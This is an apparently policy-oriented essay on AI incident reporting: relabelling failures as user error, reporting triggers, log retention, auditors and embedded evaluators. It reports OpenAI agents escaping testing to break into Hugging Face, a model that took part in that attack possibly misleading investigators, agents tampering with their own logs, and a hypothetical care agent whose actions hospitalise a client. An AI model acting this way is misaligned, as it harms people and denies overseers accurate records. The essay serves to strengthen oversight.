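The incidents that reach public databases are not typical. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news-based databases favor novel or emotive stories and serious harm, and probably miss many technical incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. The study recorded one main failure per incident and did not code the provider, the deployer or the reporting channel, so its data can't show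 whether companies and outsiders labeled the same event differently. The bias also changes over time because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, public attention increases the number of reports, while incidents that become routine may attract less coverage.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file in California. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded up to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12), and allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20.

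Public health agencies often classify an outbreak by phase when they can't count cases exactly. Abraham and colleagues adapted this approach to AI, assigning each month to one of six phases, from no known incidents to rare and under control. The phases based on the state's data matched those based on the database in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). A statistical test for sudden changes found five in the state's data and three in the database's, and only two dates coincided. Low agreement is unsurprising because newspapers ignore most minor collisions, but it makes a jump in a news-based count weak evidence of a change in what companies are doing.

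Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the database as one source among several. They show that someone who knows the industry can identify important changes from the database alone, such as Cruise's arrival in California and its withdrawal. But they had already analysed the state's figures, so this was not a blind test.

The largest attempt at record matching for AI so far is by Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event. Half of these incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed in either filing, and companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Because the researchers matched types of risk instead of accounts of individual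 events, the results show what companies leave out of their filings, but not how often they mislabel incidents. Filings for investors also aren't meant to list every harm, and most of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the Commission.

Companies' internal records are much richer. Chen and colleagues used Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, which include engineers' discussions and root causes. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. An auditor who sampled only automated alerts would therefore miss more than a third of the recorded generative AI incidents. Capture–recapture can't be applied to the published figures, because they assign each incident to either monitors or people, which leaves no overlap to count. Microsoft also doesn't allow the researchers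 to publish the actual number of incidents.

Outsiders can now re-read the texts in public databases, but these mostly contain journalists' descriptions, not companies' internal labels. Record matching is feasible where the law creates a second record, as it does for robotaxi crashes in California. Tests of the category mix also work for crashes and medical devices, but AI developers don't routinely publish counts of their failures by category. Capture–recapture with the existing databases would at best give a rough minimum for the number of incidents, because the databases draw on much of the same news. A random audit would give the best evidence about a developer's labels, but an outsider can't do one without access to the company's files.

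## What should trigger a report, and what should it contain?

Most methods for detecting relabeling need a record to examine, and the wording of a reporting rule determines whether that record exists. Suppose a city council uses an AI agent to manage home care. A clerk tells it to close duplicate client files. The agent finds 212 and displays "Close 212 files?" without listing names, and the clerk clicks yes. Nine of the files belong to people who share a surname and address with another client, and the agent cancels their visits. Eight phone the council and get their visits back the next day. The ninth, a man with diabetes, misses his insulin injections and is in hospital three days later.

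The agent's vendor calls this user error because the clerk approved the closures without checking them. Whether a regulator hears about it depends on how the reporting rules are worded.

### An outcome instead of a cause

A rule can require a report when something observable happens, such as a hospital admission, rather than when the provider concludes that its system was to blame. The provider would then describe the clerk's mistake in the report instead of using it as a reason not to file one. American medical device law treats user error this way.

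Gailmard and colleagues favour triggers based on actual events because these leave companies less discretion than periodic assessments of their own risks would. They would start with narrowly defined, severe events, since broad criteria could overwhelm the agency with inconsistent reports. But if triggers ignore what caused an event, regulators will also receive reports of accidents in which the AI system played almost no part.

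Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) and found that vague thresholds help companies avoid their duties. When it was unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to give regulators, some manufacturers denied that the problems were related to safety. One later voluntarily recalled its cars for the same problem regulators had identified.

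### A time window instead of a judgement

People go to hospital for many reasons, so the rule also needs some link between the harm and the AI system. If that link is causation, the provider is again the first to judge whether the system caused the harm. The American crash rule uses time instead, and counts a driving system as on if it was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

An agent's mistakes can take days to hurt anyone, but allowing a longer window between the agent's action and the harm also produces more coincidental reports. Suppose the agent changes the care plans of 1,000 clients a day, and one client in 5,000 goes to hospital on any given day for unrelated reasons. A one-day window would produce about one coincidental report every five days, while a 30-day window would produce about six a day. The rule can exclude most of these by also requiring that the agent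 changed a service the client relied on for their health. Staff can usually check the logs for such a change without deciding who was at fault.

### Near misses

If the man with diabetes had also phoned in time, a rule that covers only actual harm would not have required a report. In *AI Incidents*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose making near-miss reports mandatory, because near misses differ from incidents only in their outcome. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction.

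Others would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports only of grave events, such as deaths and disruptions of critical infrastructure. Aviation and banking offer precedents for giving near misses more attention. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management.

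The main objection to reporting near misses is the number of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, a company with five harmful events a year would have 1,500 near misses, and 50 such companies would send a regulator 75,000 reports.

Dixon and Frase try to limit the number of reports by excluding hazards, which they define as unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. But this gives companies another mild label for failures. The provider could say that the agent's power to close 212 files at once was a hazard, and that the eight restored files were only evidence of it.

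A list of observable events would settle most such disputes. It could include any case where an agent deletes a live record, cancels a service or exceeds its permissions, and staff have to reverse what it did. Software could record these events and send them in monthly batches, with one short entry for each. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommended exploring automated data collection, though mainly to obtain technical details. Mandatory reporting of near misses is probably workable only if the reports are this brief.

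The list should also include cases in which an attacker takes control of an agent. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such a case until it causes one of the harms the Act lists.

### Unreleased models

A developer can avoid some duties by saying that a model was still in testing. To prevent this, developers could be required to report any change an agent makes outside their test environment, whether or not the model is on sale. Researchers could still provoke deception inside a sealed test without filing a report each time.

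A developer might then claim that an outside website was part of the test. The rule should therefore accept only permission the website's owner gave beforehand, for the same reason the court in the Uber case rejected permission granted after a hack.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a new definition of AI incidents and a "national security case" that providers would have to write before deploying a frontier system. A company that commits in advance to what counts as an incident will find it harder to change that definition afterwards. But a document due at deployment would come too late for an agent that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did before it broke into Hugging Face.

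### The graver category when in doubt

Early in an investigation, a company often doesn't know how serious an event is. If it can choose the milder category while it is uncertain, it has a reason to investigate slowly. The rule can remove this reason by requiring the more serious category until the company has evidence for the milder one. The FDA already wants a device report classified as a death when nobody knows why the patient died.

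This default will make early statistics look worse than the truth and link some companies to harm they didn't cause. Companies should therefore be able to lower the category later if they give their evidence, but the record should keep both categories.

### Facts first, causes later

Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template that separates what happened from why. Reporters at first describe only observable behaviour. For example, the council could write on the first day that the agent closed 212 files and cancelled visits for nine people who still needed them. Reporters also mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, and an ID links the initial report to the follow-ups and the final report.

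However, the template also requires a suspected cause in the initial report, but "Unknown" is an option. The European Commission's form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, leaves the definitive root cause to the final report but includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" A provider convinced that the clerk was at fault could sincerely answer "nothing".

Staged reports let a company postpone an awkward explanation, so the deadline for the final report should run from the date of the first, not from a date the company controls, such as when it finishes its repairs. The regulator should also keep every version. If the company mentions in its first report that the agent listed no names, but mentions only the clerk in its last, an investigator can ask why it dropped the detail about the agent.

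### Several causes, each with evidence

Dixon and Frase want reporters to list all plausible contributing factors. They would record technical factors, such as malfunctions, separately from others, such as weak governance, missing safeguards and user misuse. A report on the home-care case could then include the clerk's approval, the uninformative confirmation message and the agent's faulty way of matching files.

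*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) gives a reason to ask specifically about design. It cites research suggesting that analyses of AI incidents tend to document the harm more than the design decisions behind it. It also describes "automation surprise", when a system behaves differently than workers expect, as it would have for a clerk who assumed that "duplicate" meant two files for one person.

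Sidhu and colleagues' template has nine boxes for suspected factors, but a reporter can tick only "User behaviour" and attach no evidence. A stricter rule would require anyone who blames a user to show what the user saw, what the user had permission to do and what warning the system gave. For misuse, the company would also have to explain which safeguards the user got past, as the EU's code of practice already calls for.

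If only "user error" and "misuse" required evidence, companies would have a reason to choose a vaguer cause, like the "insufficient information" code in medical device reports. So companies should have to justify every cause they give in the final report, and if they still answer "unknown", say what evidence is missing. This takes staff time, so it makes sense for serious events but not for the monthly lists of near misses.

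### Logs, prompts and permissions

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what belongs in a report and what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Redacted extracts relevant to the event | Complete inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times |
| Model and system | Exact versions and non-sensitive settings | Records of changes to the model and its surrounding code |
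| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do | The agent's actions, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Pustozerova and colleagues would add the agent's identity and autonomy. Investigators need to know whether the agent was using a particular employee's permissions or had its own, and who delegated the task to it. They also need to compare the autonomy its designers intended with the autonomy it exercised. For example, an agent may officially need approval for every change, while in practice one click approves 212 of them.

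An incident's label can affect how long a company keeps the logs. Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, but it rose to as much as two years when the company detected a violation of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Under such a schedule, a company could keep logs much longer for a case labeled "misuse" than for one labeled "user error". The duty to keep logs should therefore begin when the event occurs, before anyone labels it.

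The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that logs may expire before anyone recognises an attack carried out in small steps. They also warn that a compromised agent could alter its own logs, so companies need to store them in a way that reveals tampering.

### A register of events judged not reportable

The GDPR makes companies document even the data breaches they decide not to report, and an AI law could require a similar register. Each entry would record what happened, which trigger staff considered, why they thought the event didn't meet it, who decided, and where the evidence is. If the home-care provider decided that the clerk's mistake relieved it of any duty, an inspector could read its reasons and compare them with the council's complaints.

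Neither Dixon and Frase's components nor Sidhu and colleagues' template includes such a register. But Sidhu and colleagues address the related problem that an automated filter may discard an alert before anyone can decide what to do about it. They would make the filter's rules auditable and forbid it from hiding severe alerts or new types of alert.

The register would be expensive if it covered every support ticket, so it could be limited to events that a person or a monitor has flagged as possible incidents.

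### Which proposals expect wrong labels?

Wei and Heim treat evasion as a problem more explicitly than the other three proposals do. Their framework sets out seven choices:

- the system's purpose
- who reports and to whom
- the type of incident
- whether harm has already occurred
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report

They don't prescribe one design, so a legislator would still have to write the trigger.

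| Proposal | Scope | Protection against wrong labels | What still depends on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Depends on the system's purpose | Clear definitions and reports from several kinds of people | Depends on the design chosen |
| Dixon and Frase | Incidents and near misses | Several causes, and an independent agency for significant cases | Causes in all other cases |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Severe events first, others voluntary | A trigger based on actual events | Recognising that an event qualifies |
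| Sidhu and colleagues | Leaves the scope of mandatory reporting open | Observable facts, and logs that reveal tampering | Ticking the right causes |

Dixon and Frase rely most on honest reporters. They want good data for research, and the components they propose would collect it from a company that was trying to be accurate, but a less honest company could fill in the whole form and still mislead readers.

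### Privacy and trade secrets

A useful report on the home-care case might reveal the man's diabetes, the clerk's identity and how the agent matches records. To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain many reports. But without narratives, it would be almost impossible to tell from a report that its category was wrong. The deaths misfiled in medical device reports, for example, would have been almost impossible to detect this way.

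Pustozerova and colleagues also suggest giving different readers different levels of detail, which would solve much of this problem. The public could see the categories, the regulator and approved researchers could read a redacted narrative, and only investigators could see the full logs. The Federation of American Scientists similarly proposes protecting trade secrets by letting only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems.

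Pustozerova and colleagues point out that someone could attack a company's system just to trigger a report and learn the company's secrets, which is another reason for confidentiality. But outsiders have to be able to check companies' explanations to some extent, so the public version of a report should include at least the system, the date, the outcome and whether the company blames the user.

### When the gaming moves elsewhere

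Some companies that can't avoid a report by blaming the user will dispute whether the harm counts. Wei and Heim describe this happening with data breaches. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that began requiring reports in those cases, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. This suggests that a small change to a definition can affect how well companies protect data, though it doesn't show how many more breaches they reported.

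Lawmakers can make such disputes harder by basing definitions on plain facts, such as admission to hospital, instead of adjectives such as "serious". They will still need to revise the definitions. Gailmard and colleagues note that California has amended its breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, including biometric identifiers.

A company can also avoid reports by not looking for incidents, and it may not hear about them anyway because users often complain to someone else. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Deployers should therefore have to report incidents themselves and pass complaints on to the AI provider.

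Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to set targets for how quickly they detect incidents, with consequences such as an outside audit if they miss those targets. Usage figures would help a regulator identify companies that aren't looking for incidents. If two companies run similar agents and one reports 90 reversed actions per million sessions while the other reports two, the second has either a much better agent or much worse monitoring.

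### One trigger, rewritten

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is a good candidate for a redraft because it combines a judgement about the cause with an exclusion for unexpected user errors. Condensed and applied to harm to health, the current trigger is roughly this:

> A provider must report within 15 days of learning that its system's malfunction has led to serious harm to a person's health, unless an unexpected user error caused the harm.

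A stronger version for AI systems that manage care could read:

> If a person goes to hospital within 30 days after the system changed or cancelled a service they relied on for their health, the provider and the deployer must each report it within 15 days of learning, from any source, that the person went to hospital. This applies whatever the cause, including user error and misuse, and whether or not the system is on the market. If they cannot tell within 15 days whether these conditions hold, they must report as if they do. They must keep all relevant logs from the day they learn of the event. In a monthly return, the deployer must list every such change that staff had to reverse.

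The two versions would apply to the home-care case as follows, assuming the agent counts as a high-risk system and its provider blames the clerk.

| Question | Current trigger | Stronger trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clerk's approval matter? | Yes, the provider can call it an unexpected user error and file nothing | Only as one of the causes in the report |
| When do the 15 days start? | According to the provider, never | When the council or the provider learns that the man is in hospital |
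| What happens to the other eight clients? | Nobody has to report them | They appear in the council's monthly return |
| How long do the logs last? | Possibly only until the usual deletion date | Until the investigation no longer needs them |
| What does the regulator receive? | Nothing, unless the council decides that this was a serious incident | Two accounts, which it can compare |

The stronger trigger still fails if nobody connects the man's illness with the cancelled visits. The hospital may record only that he missed his insulin, and the council may never hear that he was admitted. The rule could close most of that gap by requiring the council to contact everyone whose care the agent had wrongly cancelled. In this case, that would have taken nine phone calls.

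## Who should decide the label, and what should follow from it?

Under the stronger trigger, the regulator would receive two accounts of the home-care case. The vendor would blame the clerk, and the council would probably blame the agent. Someone would still have to decide which causes to record, and at present the company that built or ran the system nearly always makes that decision.

### Four possible classifiers

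| Who classifies | Working example | Speed | Cost | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | OpenAI's misalignment framework | Days | Staff time | Complete, because the company judges itself |
| The company, subject to audit | US medical device files, which FDA inspectors may read | Days for the label, sometimes years for the check | Moderate, if the auditor reads a sample | Depends on who picks and pays the auditor |
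| A neutral receiver | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Days for urgent hazards | Moderate, because experts must read the reports | Low, but it relies on what reporters say |
| An independent investigator with legal powers | The NTSB | Often a year or two | High for each case | Fairly low, but it needs the manufacturer's expertise |

Every incident reporting scheme needs the company's first label, because somebody has to decide within hours whether to shut an agent down. That label becomes a problem when nobody revisits it.

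An audit takes much less work than classifying everything again. If checking a closed case takes four hours, one auditor can check a random 100 out of 5,000 in about ten working weeks, while checking all of them would take about ten years. But the correction may come late, as it did when the pump maker BD reread its old service records only after an FDA inspection.

Who hires the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit.

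NASA has little reason to prefer one label to another, but it can't correct another agency's files because it removes names from reports. A neutral organization that receives reports is good at collecting candid accounts, but it is poor at resolving disputes over them.

The NTSB can settle disputed cases because it can subpoena evidence, though it still needed the manufacturer's help in the Ford crashes. It lets manufacturers join an investigation to supply expertise but gives them no say in the finding of probable cause. Investigations this demanding make sense only for a few very serious events.

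A company could give each event a provisional label, an auditor it didn't choose could review a sample of closed cases, and an investigator with legal powers could take over cases involving deaths or serious intrusions. No American agency investigates failures of AI agents the way the NTSB investigates crashes.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The audits that exist in late 2026 are mostly voluntary. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators who would, among other things, "report incidents". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they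 publish.

Anthropic can still redact what outside evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal. If evaluators reported on a disputed incident under the same terms, readers would learn which label the evaluators thought was right but might be unable to check it.

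Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke its access. The objection about size may not last, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate AI incidents, but the funding doesn't make it harder for Anthropic to revoke access.

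OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, and the company can ask assessors to delay a report. The terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access and may redact non-public information.

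Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap for incident labels, because the main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce's staff found a similar event that OpenAI had filed as a research finding, they could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report, but not the public. They would also find it only by chance, since their task is to review alignment evaluations, not incident files.

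One useful term is that Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. If an assessor asked for a sample of closed "misuse" cases and the company refused, readers would see the refusal and could treat it as bad news, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer does when a salesman withholds a fact.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI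 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

Even limited access is better than testing only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show how a company labelled something that went wrong during training.

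### The White House accord's auditors

In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as self-regulation. In December, the companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

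The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments mentions incident records, so an auditor could complete the job without reviewing a single closed case. The companies also hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. A company that wanted people to believe its labels could, at little cost, let the auditor check a random sample of closed cases and publish the share that were mislabeled.

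### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI set a window of 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the data came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The seventh question was fair because many of the tasks were impossible, but it was also the one most likely to shift attention from the model to the test.

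The agreement ruled out asking whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was effective. The first question might have led to the German wiki, which company officials already knew about, according to Reuters' sources. The public learned of the wiki nine days after the review came out. OpenAI maintains that the two events were unrelated.

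The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fix gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the shared message board. They then checked whether anything was missing, in a way that is good for testing evidence a company has selected. They took 100 random messages from the board, tried to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

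Other limits were harder to overcome. The investigators could not run the main model or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They had too much text to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators accepted no fee, but they estimate that this analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

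Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, and compared the review to a crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised the problem of capture, since groups such as METR depend on the laboratories for access and must consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

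Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. They had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers while OpenAI's investigation was still under way. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. According to Fortune (2026), their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators could not correct OpenAI's because they had not seen it beforehand.

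METR's review was preliminary by its own standard. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would require running the models involved. The review still established facts that OpenAI's report left out, such as the number of agents in the attack. But it did little to check how OpenAI classifies its failures, because the company had kept that subject out of scope. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have asked about it without OpenAI's agreement.

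### Leniency and penalties

The company still compares the cost of an accurate label with that of a milder one, whoever makes the final decision. In the earlier cost model, an accurate label cost 10, a milder one cost 1 and a discovered mislabel cost 30, so relabeling had the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery was below 31%.

Leniency lowers that threshold much only if it depends on the report's accuracy. If a regulator takes 1 off the cost of every report, the costs of the two labels fall to 9 and 0, and the threshold hardly moves. If it lowers the cost of accurate reports alone, the threshold can fall much further, to 10% in the earlier example. Leniency for every report still makes silence less attractive, but it rewards a false "user error" label as much as an honest admission. Since the regulator can't tell which reports are accurate when they arrive, it should grant leniency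 provisionally and withdraw it if an audit shows that the company knew its label was false.

California's penalties for false labels are small. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Suppose an accurate label would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales, while a milder label would cost nothing unless discovered. If discovery brought the same $50 million loss plus the maximum penalty, relabeling would save money on average unless the chance of discovery was above 98%. A higher cap would help, but it would need the same good-faith exception. Otherwise companies would put every unclear event in the most serious category or wait for a lawyer to approve each sentence.

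### Protecting the report but not the facts

Fear of lawsuits may be the hardest thing to reduce among those that discourage companies from reporting, because somebody else may have a right to damages. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that mandatory AI incident reports could open the way to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, which proposes a federal incident database, argued that the reports would reduce the risk, because a company that learned from them could show a court that it had acted reasonably. Each could be right about a different company, since reports help a company that fixes what it finds but hurt one that repeatedly reports the same fault and leaves it in place.

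Full immunity would remove the fear, but the man who missed his insulin would have no claim. The usual compromise is to protect the report and leave the underlying facts open to everyone. Under a 2005 American law, for example, the analyses hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations are privileged, but the patient's medical records are not.

In the home-care case, the man's lawyers could obtain the agent's logs, the confirmation message and the clerk's permissions, and could question the clerk under oath. They could not use the report in which the vendor admitted that its file-matching method was faulty. If the report's value as evidence accounts for half the cost of 10, this protection cuts the threshold for relabeling from 31% to 14%, provided a company loses the protection when it files a false label.

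Companies may try to hide facts by putting them in the protected document. A Florida hospital used the 2005 law to withhold incident reports that the state required it to make, until Florida's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2017. Victims also can't ask for logs if they don't know that an AI system was involved. A law that protects AI incident reports should therefore require the company to tell the people it harmed that an incident took place.

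### Reports from other people

A company can control its own report much more easily than other people's reports. Users know what happened to them, deployers know what the system was supposed to do, and researchers sometimes find traces on the open internet, as they did with the wiki. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, and the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach.

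Employees usually have the best evidence that a label is misleading, but they also have the most to lose by reporting it. SB 53 gives special protection to those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A support worker who noticed an agent failure filed under "user error" would generally not qualify for this protection, and the failure would rarely be catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but only if they reasonably believe that somebody has broken a law, and mislabeling a failure is often legal.

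European law protects more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants. The AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. However, the directive's protection for people who go to the press applies mainly when the authorities have failed to act, usually within three months, or when there is a special reason such as imminent danger. It might well not have protected Amazon employees who took the Kiro story straight to a newspaper.

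The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is pending in the US Congress, with a companion bill in the House. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and it would cover warnings about a substantial danger to the public even if the danger breaks no existing law. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

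Embedded evaluators are a poor substitute for these protections. According to NPR, if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who suspects that a manager has mislabelled an incident is unlikely to want the company to hear of it first.

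Several weak channels can together deter a company from relabeling failures. Suppose an inspector, a deployer, a researcher and an employee each have a 10% chance of exposing a false label. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%, just above the 31% threshold. With only three, it is 27%, and the company still gains by relabeling. The calculation doesn't hold if all four rely on the same company log, because the company could defeat them all by deleting it. Channels therefore add the most deterrence when they draw on different evidence.

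### What to reward besides a low count

An AI company that ties bonuses to a low incident count should expect managers to reduce the number of incidents recorded rather than the number that occur, as managers at Dallas/Fort Worth did with errors.

Suppose two teams run similar agents. One records 40 agent failures in a year, and an auditor disputes 1 of 50 labels on its closed cases. The other records 12 failures, and the auditor disputes 15 of 50. A bonus for low counts would go to the second team. The measures below would be harder to improve by relabeling, though people could game each of them too.

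| What to reward | How people could game it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that an auditor confirms in a random sample | Choose vague causes that nobody can refute | Count "unknown" as wrong if the evidence was available |
| Serious events that staff find before outsiders do | File many trivial events | Let the auditor set the threshold |
| A short time between the event and the first record | Record a later date for the event | Take the time from the system's logs |
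| Repairs that prevent a repeat | Give the repeat a different name | Match events by what the agent did |

None of these rewards a team for running a safer agent, so the company still needs a measure of harm. The number of reversed actions per million sessions would be enough, because software can count reversals before anyone chooses a cause. The board committees due to meet under the White House accord could ask for both this rate and the share of labels the auditor rejected. If the reversal rate fell while the share of rejected labels rose, the committees would have reason to doubt the improvement.

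Published rates would also help careful companies. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will take the blame for harm that the least responsible one causes. Airlines benefit from such statistics because customers can see how safe flying is per mile. AI companies can't yet offer customers a comparable figure, and one based on each company's own labels would not be convincing.
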